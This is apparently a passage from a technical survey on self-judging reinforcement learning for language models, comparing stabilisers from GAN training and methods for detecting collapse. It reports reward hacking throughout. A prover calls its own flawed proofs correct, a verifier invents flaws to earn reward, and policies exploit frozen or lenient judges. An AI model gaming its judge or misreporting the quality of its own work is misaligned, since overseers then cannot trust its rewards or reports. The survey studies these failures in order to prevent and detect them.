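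Mathematicians scored a sample of model-written proofs as 1 (complete), 0.5 (minor errors) or 0 (fatally flawed). A judge model, called the verifier, wrote an analysis of each proof and gave it a score. Its reward was 1 minus the difference between its score and the expert's, so it could earn full reward by scoring a flawed proof correctly while inventing the flaws. The mathematicians therefore also graded the analyses, and these grades were used to train a second judge, the meta-verifier, to check whether the reported flaws were real. Multiplying the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's score raised the average quality of the verifier's analyses, as measured by the meta-verifier itself, from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in scoring proofs.

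The prover started from the verifier's weights but did not inherit its strictness. When asked to write a proof and assess it in one response, it tended to call the proof correct even where the verifier easily found errors. Shao and colleagues then rewarded honest assessment. For a response in the right format, the reward was

$$0.76\,s + 0.24\,(1-|s'-s|)\,m$$

where $s$ is the verifier's score for the proof, $s'$ is the prover's own score, and $m$ is the quality of its self-assessment. If the proof is worthless and the prover gives it full marks, the reward is 0. If the prover gives it 0 and explains the flaw well, the reward is 0.24. A sound proof with an accurate assessment earns 1. So the prover does judge its own work, but it can't raise its reward by praising it.

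As the prover improved, its errors became harder to find, and the verifier needed new examples. At first, experts labelled these with the model's help. In the last two rounds, an automatic process replaced the experts. The verifier analysed each new proof many times, and the meta-verifier checked every analysis that reported a flaw. A proof received a low score if the meta-verifier confirmed enough of the analyses that scored it lowest, and full marks if it confirmed none of the reported flaws. The process discarded unclear cases.

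Those last rounds resemble a GAN whose discriminator has stopped seeing real data. Repeated analysis can catch flaws that a single reading misses, but not a kind of error that the verifier and meta-verifier both overlook. Shao and colleagues report that the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgment, but they give no figure. The final results did have an outside check, because experts marked the competition proofs. With extensive search, the model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a university competition where the best human score was 90.

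Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, extends the idea to tasks that experts can't just mark right or wrong. According to the *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025), the model writes several answers to a general request, then acts as a critic and compares them in pairs against written criteria, some of which are meant to discourage reward hacking. The critic first learns from human and other preference data. During reinforcement learning, it keeps training on the policy's latest answers to tasks with checkable results, such as maths and code.

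This gives the critic nearly as steady a supply of evidence as a discriminator gets, but only on tasks that can be checked. If two programs look equally good and only one passes its tests, the critic can learn which features misled it. It is uncertain whether that makes it a better judge of short stories. The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* says that the training improved creative writing and other skills, but its account of the method includes no measurement of how much the checkable tasks helped the critic on other tasks.

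### Fixed and fresh real data

How much outside evidence a loop needs also depends on whether that evidence keeps up with the model. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD*, Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) studied this in a simpler loop, with no judge or reward. They trained a series of image models, each from scratch on data that included images from earlier models in the series.

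When the models trained only on generated pictures, quality and variety declined within five generations. Adding the same real photographs to every generation's data slowed the decline but did not stop it. Adding enough new real data each time stopped the decline, and quality then settled at a level that didn't depend on how good the first model was.

A bell curve shows why variety disappears. Suppose each generation draws 100 numbers from the current curve and fits a new curve to them. Each fit gets the spread slightly wrong, and these errors multiply, so the typical variance halves about every 69 generations. Alemohammad and colleagues proved that the variance eventually shrinks to zero. Picking typical samples, as developers often do to get better-looking pictures, speeds up the loss. If each generation samples with 70% of the current variance, the variance halves about every two generations.

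In their simulations with such selection, adding a modest amount of generated data made the models more accurate than training on fresh real data alone, because the generated data carried over information from earlier real samples. Adding more than a threshold amount made the models less accurate, and stronger selection lowered that threshold. A self-judging loop selects strongly because it trains the model towards outputs the judge prefers. By analogy, smaller amounts of its own output may be enough to harm it, but the simulations had no reward that could favour correct answers.

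The need for fresh data doesn't apply directly to GANs or to checked loops. A GAN can reuse one fixed dataset throughout training because its discriminator is trained with labels that mark which samples are generated, whereas the image models in the series learnt from generated pictures as if they were real. An answer key similarly separates right answers from wrong ones however often a loop reuses it, which may be why true answers for 10% of problems kept Rentschler and Roberts' self-judged training stable. An interpreter can also check problems created after training began.

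### Tasks without a right answer

An essay or a research report has nothing to run and no proof to check. The most direct substitute for a discriminator's real samples is human writing. RARO trained its judge against expert-written poems, but this requires a good human answer to each training prompt, and the judge can learn to spot differences unrelated to quality. He and colleagues also describe methods that reward a model for predicting the next words of existing text. Such text is abundant, but the reward measures how well the model predicts what people wrote, which may be quite different from writing something better.

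*EnGRICH* (2026) uses human critiques to train the judge, a model that compares two answers. A frozen model then checks whether each critique the judge writes covers a list of up to five points that matter for that pair. The frozen model doesn't see which answer the judge chose, so a lucky choice can't affect how it assesses the reasoning. But another language model writes the list without seeing the human critiques, so any point it overlooks won't count in this check.

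Developers can also test a judge before relying on it. *Reward Engine* (2026), a system for agents that use software tools on open-ended tasks, looks for cases that a reward scores wrongly. It accepts a repair only if the new version still handles the earlier cases, then freezes the reward while it is in use. Freezing the reward keeps the policy from changing its own judge, but any flaw the tests missed remains until the next round of repairs.

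Kimi K2.5, the successor to Kimi K2, combines several of these approaches. The *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes using programs to reward tasks with checkable results and model-based judges to assess qualities such as helpfulness, relevance and appearance. In some settings, such as coding and search, the judges' scores supplement a checked reward. The judges use several alternative sets of criteria so that an answer can't score well on all of them by exploiting one. Creative writing may have no checked reward, though, and using different criteria offers little protection against a weakness in the model that applies them all.

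## Stabilisers from adversarial training that carry over, and those that do not

Outside evidence alone doesn't make training stable. A GAN's discriminator sees real pictures in every batch, yet GAN training can still cycle, collapse or diverge. Most known remedies act on the discriminator, for instance by limiting how steeply its scores change or how quickly it forgets old samples. A self-judging loop can use such a remedy only if its judge has the component that the remedy acts on. For example, a weight penalty can't be applied to a majority vote, because the vote has no weights of its own.

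### What a current GAN needs

Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025), in *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!*, tested how few remedies a GAN can manage with. Their model, R3GAN, relies on two. One is the gradient penalty that rescued the Dirac-GAN, applied at both real and generated pictures. The other is a pairwise loss. An ordinary discriminator scores each picture on its own, whereas R3GAN's discriminator minimises

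$$-\log\sigma\bigl(D(x)-D(G(z))\bigr)$$

where $x$ is a real picture, $G(z)$ is a generated one, and $D$ is a score that can take any value. The discriminator does better by scoring the real picture higher, and the generator does better by closing or reversing the gap.

Comparing each generated picture with a real one is meant to prevent mode collapse. When a discriminator scores pictures separately, a single boundary may divide the real pictures from the generated ones, and the generator can then succeed by moving all its output just past that boundary. The paired comparison keeps a boundary near every real picture. The pairwise loss still needs the gradient penalty, because training can otherwise circle, as it does in the Dirac-GAN.

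They tested both remedies on StackedMNIST, a set of pictures that each combine three handwritten digits, which makes 1,000 kinds.

| Discriminator's loss | Gradient penalty on | Kinds produced |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise | Real and generated pictures | 1,000 |
| Separate scores | Real and generated pictures | 693 |
| Either | Real pictures only | Training diverged |

In this test, the penalty kept training stable and the pairwise loss restored variety. An older remedy, which gives the discriminator a measure of how much the pictures in a batch differ, had raised the number of kinds only from 857 to 881, though in a different network.

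The two remedies also let Huang and colleagues drop the many tricks in StyleGAN2, a widely used image GAN. Removing the tricks worsened its score on pictures of faces from 7.5 to 12.5 (lower is better). The new loss improved the score to 11.7, and a more modern network design accounted for most of the recovery, bringing it to 7.0.

### Language models trained against a critic

The closest test of whether such remedies transfer comes from language models trained against a critic, a judge trained alongside the model to tell real answers from generated ones. SPIN, an early version published by Zixiang Chen and colleagues in 2024, had no separate critic. The model from the previous round answers every prompt in a dataset. Training then makes the dataset's answer more likely relative to that model's answer, using a loss like DPO's with the previous model as the reference.

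Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed in *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* that SPIN amounts to adversarial training. Its implicit critic scores an answer by $\beta\log(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi^k(y\mid x))$, where $\pi^k$ is the previous model, so one set of weights serves as both policy and critic. SPIN always treats the dataset's answer as better than the model's own, which can mislead training when the two are equally good.

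GAD, from *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2025), uses a separate critic to train a small student model on the text of a stronger teacher, GPT-5-Chat. The critic starts as a copy of the student with an added score output, and learns with R3GAN's pairwise loss to score the teacher's answer above the student's. The student trains with GRPO on the critic's scores. On held-out chat prompts, with GPT-4o as judge, the 7-billion-parameter student scored 48.7 before training, 49.2 after plain imitation of the teacher, and 50.8 after GAD.

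GAD worked best when the two models were well matched at the start. Both first warm up for one pass through the data, the student by imitating the teacher and the critic by comparing the student's answers with the teacher's. Skipping the student's warm-up lowered the final score to 49.7, which Ye and colleagues attribute to the critic telling student from teacher too easily. When only the critic's warm-up was skipped, the score fell to 49.0, no better than plain imitation.

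Liu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Adversarial Reasoner*, kept a reward based on the answer key and added a critic that marks short sections of the reasoning as sound or unsound. They warned that a co-trained critic may drift towards approving everything, as the approving judge does in the toy model, so they gave the critic two training rewards. One is for telling reference reasoning from generated reasoning, and the other is for giving marks that match whether the final answer was right. The table gives accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, averaged over 30 runs.

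| Reward for the policy | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Answer key alone | 56.3 |
| Answer key and frozen critic | 58.6 |
| Answer key and critic trained to match correctness | 59.4 |
| Answer key and critic trained to spot generated reasoning | 60.2 |
| Answer key and critic trained on both | 61.3 |

The differences between neighbouring rows are small for a test with 30 problems, but the order was the same on the 2025 problems. The policy's entropy barely changed during training, so the gain did not come with the usual loss of variety.

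*Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues, 2026) removed the answer key from the policy's reward. In its system, RAL, the reward is a critic's estimate of the probability that an answer came from a reference set. The critic reads the prompt and one answer, without the reasoning. On four-digit multiplication, the policy reached 94.9% accuracy, compared with 93.8% when the answer key supplied the reward. Training with the critic ran for longer, and the difference is within the uncertainty. Every reference answer in this task was correct, so the critic had still learnt from an answer key.

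RAL worked better with larger critics. On a coding version of Countdown, a policy with 1.7 billion parameters scored 0.72 on average with a critic of its own size and 0.88 with a critic of 32 billion parameters. Ye and colleagues found no such benefit with GAD, where raising the critic from 3 to 7 billion parameters lowered a 3-billion-parameter student's score from 48.9 to 47.8. The results may differ because RAL doesn't update the critic while the critic's accuracy is above a threshold, which is meant to keep a strong critic from getting too far ahead of the policy. Neither team tested this explanation.

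RARO, described earlier, is the only one of these recent systems in which the policy and critic share weights. Cai and colleagues found that sharing weights mattered less than the critic's ability to reason. When the critic had to decide without first writing out its reasoning, it declared every comparison a tie, and accuracy on the harder maths problems fell from 41.3% to 35.9%.

Other work trains a single model as policy and reward model without making the two roles opponents. URPO, from 2025, mixes human preference pairs, problems with checkable answers and open-ended instructions in one GRPO loop, and the model scores its own answers to the open-ended instructions. SPARK, also from 2025, reuses rollouts already marked against an answer key to teach the model to judge. In both, the judging role learns from outside labels, so neither shows that a model can keep its judgement accurate on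 its own. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a 2026 survey, concludes that a judge and policy that adapt together can settle on shared errors unless outside preferences or real competition constrain them.

### Limits on how steeply scores change

A gradient penalty discourages a discriminator from changing its score sharply when a picture changes slightly. Spectral normalisation serves a similar purpose by dividing each layer's weight matrix by the largest factor by which it can stretch an input, so that no layer can magnify a small difference.

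Not every gradient penalty makes training converge. Mescheder and colleagues showed that the Dirac-GAN doesn't converge with WGAN-GP, a popular method that pulls the discriminator's slope towards 1 instead of 0. This happens because a sloping discriminator keeps pushing a generator that is already in the right place.

Neither method transfers directly to text, where an answer can't change by an arbitrarily small amount. In a model that judges itself, spectral normalisation would also restrict the weights used to generate the answers. A closer counterpart would penalise the judge for giving different scores to two wordings of the same answer. This is plausible but untested in a self-judging loop.

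Another option is to limit the size of the scores. SPIN's implicit reward has no upper limit, so Li and colleagues added a penalty of weight $c$ on the squared reward. With this penalty, the best reward for an answer is

$$r(x,y)=\frac{1}{c}\cdot\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)-\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi^*(y\mid x)+\pi(y\mid x)}$$

where $\pi^*$ is the distribution of the dataset's answers. The reward always lies between $-1/c$ and $1/c$. If the dataset gives an answer 60% of the time and the model gives it one time in a million, the logarithm of the ratio is about 13.3, but the bounded reward is just under $1/c$. The formula is a rescaled version of Goodfellow and colleagues' best discriminator, $2D^*-1$ divided by $c$. RAL's reward, the critic's probability, has the same form apart from scale. Bou and colleagues chose it over an unbounded score because training was more stable.

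These limits have less effect under GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Shrinking all the differences between scores tenfold leaves the advantages unchanged, so a penalty changes the update only if it changes the order or relative spacing of the scores. RARO avoids this because Cai and colleagues removed the division. But the toy model suggests that even without the division, flattening an approving judge's scores would only slow the runaway.

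### Faster, slower and frozen judges

Some GANs use separate learning rates for the two networks, usually so that the discriminator can keep up with the generator. Mescheder and colleagues found that this didn't make the Dirac-GAN, a toy model, converge. If its discriminator learns four times as fast, the parameters still circle the equilibrium, but twice as fast.

If the judge in a self-judging loop drifts towards approving the model's output, it helps to do the opposite and slow the judge's learning or, in the extreme case, freeze it. Without an anchor or damping, making such a judge learn a hundred times more slowly increases the error's doubling time from 0.7 to 7 units of time.

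Freezing the model that supplies the labels can prevent collapse. In majority-vote training on DAPO, He and colleagues found that training stayed stable when the labels came from the original model instead of the current one. But freezing a critic makes it easier to exploit. Ye and colleagues trained a critic on a fixed student's answers, froze it, and then used it to train the student. After about 300 steps, the student was writing answers of up to 1,300 tokens, far from the teacher's style. When the critic was trained alongside the student, training ran for thousands of steps with no sign of this exploitation.

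A frozen judge can also cause mode collapse. Bou and colleagues asked a model for a research abstract without naming a field, and used Claude Haiku 4.5 as the frozen judge. They showed Haiku each generated abstract beside a real one, told it that the real ones were biomedical, and asked it to pick the real one. The reward rose steadily, but 125 of the final 128 abstracts were about microplastics and Pacific oysters. With a co-trained critic, nearly all the abstracts became biomedical, and their variety dipped before returning to about its starting level. The two critics also differed in model and scoring method, so freezing may not explain the whole difference.

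Freezing the judge helps when its updates would be based on the model's own verdicts, because those updates can make it more approving, though freezing leaves the judge's original flaws in place. When the updates would be based on real answers, freezing removes a safeguard, because those updates correct the judge.

An averaged judge is a compromise. RAL's hardest experiment, which generates abstracts for grant proposals, keeps two copies of the critic. One trains normally with weights $\phi$. The other supplies the rewards, and its weights $\bar\phi$ follow slowly:

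$$\bar\phi \leftarrow (1-\tau)\,\bar\phi+\tau\,\phi$$

At $\tau = 0.1$, the rewards take about seven updates to reflect half of a sudden change in the trained copy. Using an averaged copy in this way resembles historical averaging, a GAN remedy that penalises a network for moving away from the average of its past weights. Bou and colleagues introduced the averaged copy together with a store of old answers, so its separate effect is unclear.

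One version of *Co-rewarding* applies model averaging to training without ground-truth answers, taking its majority-vote labels from a slowly averaged copy of the model. The paper reports steadier training than with a plain majority vote. But the average still follows the model, so an error that lasts long enough will reach the labels.

### Replay of old samples

A discriminator that trains only on current samples can forget how to recognise earlier ones. Replay counters this by adding stored samples to the discriminator's batches. Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, tested replay in GAD by replacing half of each discriminator batch with recent comparisons from a store of 4,096. The student still trained only on its newest answers, and the discriminator processed as many comparisons as before.

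Replay raised the average score by 1.0 to 2.0 points across two students and three evaluating models. Scores were higher with replay in all 24 combinations of student, evaluator and test set, although the combinations shared prompts and so weren't independent. In one run of 748 updates, the critic's accuracy on fresh answers fell below chance once with replay and six times without it.

Ma and colleagues explain the benefit with a formula for the critic's best score:

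$$r^*(x,y)=\log\frac{\tau(y\mid x)}{q(y\mid x)}+\text{constant}$$

Here $\tau$ is the teacher's distribution over answers, and $q$ is the distribution of the student answers on which the critic trains. Suppose the teacher gives a correct answer 80% of the time and the student currently gives it 20% of the time, with one wrong answer making up the rest. The correct answer then scores 2.77 more than the wrong one. If stored answers fill half of the batch and half of them are correct, the gap shrinks to 2.01, so the score reacts less to a temporary dip in the student's performance. With only two kinds of answer, GRPO's division by the standard deviation would cancel this change. In practice there are many kinds, and replay can alter the relative spacing of their scores.

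RARO depended more heavily on replay. Without it, the critic's reward began to swing widely after about 300 steps, and the critic eventually rated every comparison a tie, which left the policy with nothing to learn from. In RAL's grant experiment, the critic's accuracy on new abstracts also fell and recovered repeatedly, but its accuracy on stored abstracts stayed high. The policy was apparently finding new ways to fool the critic rather than returning to old ones.

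Self-judging loops can store past problems or answers too. *R-Diverse* keeps a memory bank of past problems, and *Temporal Self-Rewarding* takes rejected answers from an earlier model. Both improved results. But in adversarial training, the critic's stored samples have reliable labels because the program records which answers the model wrote. If a self-judging loop stores its own judgments, replay also preserves the mistakes in them.

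### Rewards for variety

Minibatch discrimination lets a discriminator compare the samples in a batch. If dogs make up a third of the real pictures, only about one in 6,600 batches of eight real pictures will contain only dogs. The discriminator can therefore reject a batch of eight generated dogs even if each one looks perfect.

A self-judging loop can give a similar reward directly. R-Zero's repetition penalty does this for problems, but it compares only their wording. EVOL-RL, a 2025 method, does it for answers. It starts from a majority vote and also rewards rollouts whose reasoning differs from that of the others in the group. A rollout with the majority answer always earns more than one with a minority answer, and novelty determines the ranking among majority rollouts and among minority rollouts. Its reported accuracy is higher than that of the majority vote alone, both with a single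 attempt and with several.

The discriminator learns from real batches how much variety is normal, whereas the designer of a novelty reward has to choose the amount. EVOL-RL also protects variety only in the reasoning, so a correct minority answer still loses to a wrong majority. In principle, the reward could even favour the collapse that He and colleagues saw in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, because the rollouts contained different random text but all gave the same answer.

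### Pairwise comparison

Pairwise losses helped in two of the critic systems. When Ye and colleagues replaced GAD's pairwise loss with one that classifies each answer separately, the 3-billion-parameter student's score fell from 48.9 to 47.9 on prompts like those in training and from 47.9 to 46.4 on other prompt sets. In RARO, judging answers separately lowered accuracy on the harder maths problems from 41.3% to 36.9%. Cai and colleagues explain that as the policy approaches expert level, a critic with no expert answer for comparison can only guess, so its rewards become noisy.

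The option of declaring a tie also helped with this. RARO's critic learnt to use it for about 70% of comparisons, and accuracy was 38.6% without it. RAL's critic scores answers one at a time, which shows that pairing isn't essential. *GLARE* (2026), which predicts how a meeting will continue, ranks the real continuation above several of the model's own.

A self-judging loop can compare answers in pairs, as *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* did with judgments. This removes any bonus the judge gives to all answers equally. In R3GAN, the pairwise loss also protects variety by keeping a boundary near each real sample. That protection doesn't carry over, because both answers in the loop's pairs come from the model and there are no real samples.

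Even with real samples, a pairwise loss doesn't guarantee that the student covers the full range of the teacher's answers. Ye and colleagues tested GAD on a toy task in which the teacher's answers formed several clusters and the student could produce only a single bell curve. GAD concentrated the student's answers on a cluster it could reach, whereas plain imitation spread them across all the clusters.

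### Several judges

Some GANs use several discriminators so that a sample has to fool more than one. Suppose each of three judges accepts a certain trick 30% of the time. All three accept it 2.7% of the time if their errors are independent, but as much as 30% of the time if they share the same weakness.

The evidence from language models is closer to the second case. Rentschler and Roberts averaged the verdicts of four models, and accuracy still collapsed late in training. Judges trained on similar text may share many weaknesses, and judges made by prompting one model in different ways probably share more.

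In the other version of *Co-rewarding*, the model answers both the original problem and a reworded version, and the majority answer to each serves as the label for the other. This can expose an error caused by a misleading phrase, but not a false rule that the model applies to both versions. A model that answers 1 to everything would earn full reward on both. *Co-rewarding* reports better results and steadier training than with a single vote, so the second vote seems to delay the damage even though it isn't independent of the first.

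### The KL penalty anchors the policy, not the judge

The KL penalty is already a common stabiliser in language-model training. Unlike the GAN remedies above, it acts on the policy and doesn't make the judge more accurate. In the toy model, when the judge is approving, anchoring the policy stops the runaway only if the judge is also damped and the anchoring and damping together are strong enough.

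The evidence for the KL penalty is mixed. He et al. tuned it along with other settings, and the best combination delayed but didn't prevent the collapse of majority-vote training. In the experiments that used gpt-oss-120b as a referee, the penalty didn't stop policies from exploiting their frozen judges. RAL's abstract experiment used a KL weight of 0.05, the largest in that paper, and the run with Haiku still collapsed onto oysters. GAD and RARO both use a weight of 0.001, but neither paper compares this with using no penalty.

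Weights this small hardly restrict where training can end up. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the best policy under the penalty can multiply the odds of one answer over another by as much as $e^{1/\beta}$, which is about 485 million at $\beta = 0.05$. GRPO weakens the penalty further because it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which is at most 0.5 in this range. The penalty can still reduce how much the policy changes at each step, which may explain why it delays some collapses.

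A much stronger penalty would also prevent useful learning. To limit the factor to 10, $\beta$ would have to be about 0.43. A correct answer that starts at 1% probability could then rise to only about 9%. The penalty measures only distance from the reference model, so it limits this improvement in the same way as a drift towards a mistake.

SPIN resets the reference model every round, so the penalty limits how much the model can change in each round but not its total drift.

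The last table summarises how well each stabiliser carries over to a loop without real answers.

| Stabiliser | Nearest counterpart in a self-judging loop | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient penalty | Bounded scores, or similar scores for rewordings | Bounded scores work in RAL, whose critic sees real answers | Plausible but untested |
| Spectral normalisation | None for a vote; for a self-judge, it would also restrict the policy | None | No counterpart |
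| Separate learning rates | Frozen or delayed judge | Frozen labels prevented collapse on DAPO; policies exploited frozen critics | Tested, mixed |
| Historical averaging | Slowly averaged judge | *Co-rewarding* reports steadier training | Tested, helps |
| Replay | Stored problems and earlier answers | Gains in *R-Diverse* and Temporal Self-Rewarding | Tested, helps |
| Minibatch discrimination | Rewards for novelty | Gains in EVOL-RL, but a wrong majority still wins | Tested, helps with variety |
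| Pairwise loss | Comparisons between the model's own answers | Gains in GAD and RARO depend on real answers | No full counterpart |
| Several discriminators | Judge panels or reworded questions | *Co-rewarding* improved; a panel of four still failed | Tested, mixed |
| KL penalty (not from GANs) | Already in use | Delays some collapses and fails to stop others | Tested, mixed |

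## Detecting failure before accuracy falls

None of these stabilisers prevents every failure, so a developer also needs to notice early when a run is going wrong. They can't tell from the reward alone, because it rises both when the model improves and when it learns to satisfy a faulty judge. GAN researchers had a similar problem with the discriminator's loss and began to measure samples in other ways.

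### What GAN researchers measure instead of the loss

*Wasserstein GAN* (2017) used the original GAN's loss to estimate the distance between real and generated data throughout training. The estimate usually stayed flat or rose, even while the pictures improved. As Arjovsky and Bottou explained, this happens because a discriminator can reject even convincing pictures almost perfectly. The paper's proposed loss followed picture quality much more closely.

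If researchers know which kinds of output the data contain, they can run a classifier over the samples and count the kinds, as with the 1,000 kinds in StackedMNIST. Ordinary photographs come with no such list. A common substitute is the Fréchet Inception Distance, which passes real and generated pictures through an image-recognition network and compares the mean and spread of the resulting features. For a single feature, the distance is

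$$(\mu_r-\mu_g)^2+(\sigma_r-\sigma_g)^2$$

where $\mu$ is the mean, $\sigma$ the standard deviation, and $r$ and $g$ stand for real and generated. Suppose the real pictures have mean 0 and standard deviation 2. A generator with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 has lost half the spread and scores 1. A generator with mean 1 and standard deviation 2 has the full spread in the wrong place and also scores 1. To tell such cases apart, researchers report precision, the share of generated pictures that lie close to real ones, and recall, the share of real pictures that lie close to generated ones. A generator that draws only perfect dogs has high precision and low recall.

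In *Skill Rating for Generative Models*, Olsson, Bhupatiraju and colleagues (2018) measured a generator's progress without relying on chosen features. They saved 20 checkpoints of the generator and discriminator from one training run and played every generator against every discriminator. In each match, the discriminator judged a batch of generated pictures and a batch of real ones, and the generator's win rate was the share of pictures the discriminator got wrong. Including real pictures kept a discriminator from doing well by calling everything fake. The average win rate tracked progress about as well as standard measures did.

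Skill ratings like those of chess players still worked when matches between distant checkpoints were left out. On hand-drawn apples, the Fréchet distance stopped improving at iteration 1,300, while the drawings and the skill rating kept getting better. *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* (2018) points out that people can also play as discriminators. But each match scores pictures one at a time, so a generator with little variety can still do well.

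### Accuracy and variety in a self-judging loop

A self-judging loop has no real samples in its batches, but a developer can hold back a small set of problems with known answers. For $M$ such problems with $N$ rollouts each, the reward-accuracy gap is

$$\frac{1}{MN}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\sum_{j=1}^{N}(r_{ij}-c_{ij})$$

where $r_{ij}$ is the loop's reward for a rollout and $c_{ij}$ is 1 if the rollout is correct and 0 otherwise. If five of eight answers to "What is 17 × 24?" are 398, two are 408 and one is 418, the average majority-vote reward is 0.625, the accuracy is 0.25, and the gap is 0.375. Under a majority vote the gap can't be negative, because the correct answer never has more votes than the winner. A healthy run therefore has a positive gap too, and the warning sign is a rise from its starting level.

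The accuracy of the vote also matters, since the vote supplies the labels. *Evolving Language Models without Labels* (2025), which introduced EVOL-RL, tracked the accuracy of a vote among 16 answers. Under plain majority-vote training, accuracy rose early and then largely levelled off, whereas with EVOL-RL's novelty reward it kept rising. Once the vote's accuracy has levelled off and single answers have matched it, a further rise in reward means only that the model's answers agree more often.

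Counting modes has two analogues, one within each prompt and one across prompts. Within a prompt, if answer $a$ has share $p_a$ of the rollouts, the effective number of answers is $1/\sum_a p_a^2$. It is about 2.1 in the multiplication example and 1 when all rollouts agree. A fall to 1 isn't alarming in itself. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained a model on the 30 problems of AIME 2024. The model settled on a single response to nearly every problem, but its accuracy stayed high.

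Across prompts, the useful number is the share of problems that have the same majority answer:

$$S=\max_a \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\mathbf{1}[\text{maj}(x_i)=a]$$

If the most common true answer is 1, and it is correct for 2% of the problems, a healthy $S$ is near 0.02. In *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026), a model answered 64 ten-option questions with a single letter each, and training mostly led it to give the same letter for all of them.

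Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, explains how this sameness spreads. In Ding's model, each problem has its own adjustable number, and all problems share one more. With $N$ problems, each separate number gets $1/N$ of the training signal, while the shared number gets signal from every problem. As long as many problems are undecided, a small chance shift in the shared number grows. With enough problems, this shift can flip the minority answers before they settle, which would explain why large training sets collapse and small ones don't. In simulations near the critical size, chance determined the outcome within about the first 100 passes through the data, so a developer should check $S$ from the start.

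Ding also trained a small Transformer on a task with two possible answers and added a bonus for keeping the pooled answers balanced. The network kept giving both answers about equally often, but its accuracy fell to chance because its answers followed a pattern unrelated to the task. A low $S$ therefore rules out only one kind of collapse.

The counterpart of recall is pass@k at a large $k$. If $c$ of $n$ sampled answers to a problem are correct, the usual estimate is

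$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

If one of 16 sampled answers is correct, pass@8 is 0.5. Pass@k is of little use for multiple-choice problems, where random guessing among ten options gives a pass@64 of 99.9%. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) used pass@k at large $k$ to study training with verifiable rewards. By that standard, most updates in ordinary runs were overtraining.

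### Drift, ties and a second judge

The KL divergence from the starting model shows how far the policy has moved, but it can't distinguish learning from damage.

As a counterpart to the GAN tournament, a developer can test every saved solver on every round's problems and put the accuracies in a table, which can reveal cycling. A similar table exposed R-Zero's reversals in difficulty. The developer can also record which problems in a fixed set each checkpoint solves. This shows when the model solves a problem, later fails it and then solves it again, a pattern that average accuracy can miss.

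Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, measured how often a judge fails to separate answers. For a group of $m$ answers, the tie rate is the share of pairs with equal rewards:

$$\frac{1}{\binom{m}{2}}\sum_{a<b}\mathbf{1}[r_a=r_b]$$

In their example, six of eight answers get a reward of 0.8, one gets 0.6 and one gets 0, so 15 of the 28 pairs (53.6%) are ties. They also counted uniform groups, in which every answer gets the same reward and GRPO has no learning signal.

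Their judges marked answers against a list of criteria. With a small judge on science questions, marking all the criteria in one call rather than separately raised the tie rate from 26% to 64% and the share of uniform groups from 3% to 34%. The trained policy's score on similar questions fell from 0.516 to 0.494. With a larger judge on medical questions, leaving out the written critique raised ties from 35% to 69% and uniform groups from 6% to 39%, but the policy's score barely changed (0.323 without the critique and 0.321 with it). A high tie rate shows that much of the sampling is wasted, but it doesn't predict how much the policy's score will fall. Majority votes normally produce many ties (a split of five to three gives 46%), so the tie rate is most useful when compared with its own earlier values.

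A second judge that has no part in training can expose flaws in the first. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used a 235-billion-parameter model as the second judge. One of its measures covers only apparent improvements, the answers that the training reward scores above the starting model's, and counts how many of them the second judge labels as reward hacking.

Raw agreement between two judges can mislead when both are lenient. If one passes 98% of answers and the other 95%, they will agree on about 93% by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

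$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, so 93% agreement in this example gives a kappa of about 0. A falling kappa is a reason to inspect the answers, but a steady kappa is weaker evidence that nothing is wrong, because some policies have fooled their own judge, gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1 all at the same time.

### How early the signals move

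Pu and colleagues tested how much damage results when their data gate admits programs that fail its check. They rewarded the solver for agreement and admitted a fixed share of the failed programs, in seven settings ranging from none to all. The table gives averages from late in training. The mixed test combines several tasks, and the model scored about 0.31 on it before training.

| Failed programs admitted | What changed |
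|---|---|
| 5% | The reward-accuracy gap rose from 0.16 to 0.44, while accuracy on the training task barely moved, from 0.674 to 0.668 |
| 20% | Accuracy on the training task was still 0.651 |
| 40% | Accuracy on the training task was 0.004, but the mixed test still gave 0.329 |
| 70% | The mixed test gave 0.305, slightly below its starting level |

The gap was the most sensitive measure. The mixed average was the least sensitive because it included easier and less related tasks. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a similar problem. Some models that had learnt to exploit a biased judge got worse at the tasks they had trained on but lost little on Arena-Hard. An audit set should therefore resemble the training problems.

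The thresholds in the table are amounts of leakage, so they don't show how many steps of warning the gap would give. In a further run, Pu and colleagues trained with a strict gate for 150 steps and then admitted 5% of failed programs. Accuracy matched the strict run until step 400, but by step 450 it was 0.420, compared with 0.674 in the strict run. Damage can evidently build for 250 steps before accuracy shows it. This result is hard to reconcile with the accuracy of 0.668 in the run that leaked 5% from the start, and the difference suggests that the exact thresholds are unreliable.

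Some signals change too late to warn of failure. Shafayat and colleagues found that the majority-vote reward and the KL divergence both jumped at about the point where accuracy collapsed. Token entropy may also change too late. In *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026), it fell by 62% between steps 50 and 200 of a run with verifiable rewards, the same period in which pass@10 collapsed.

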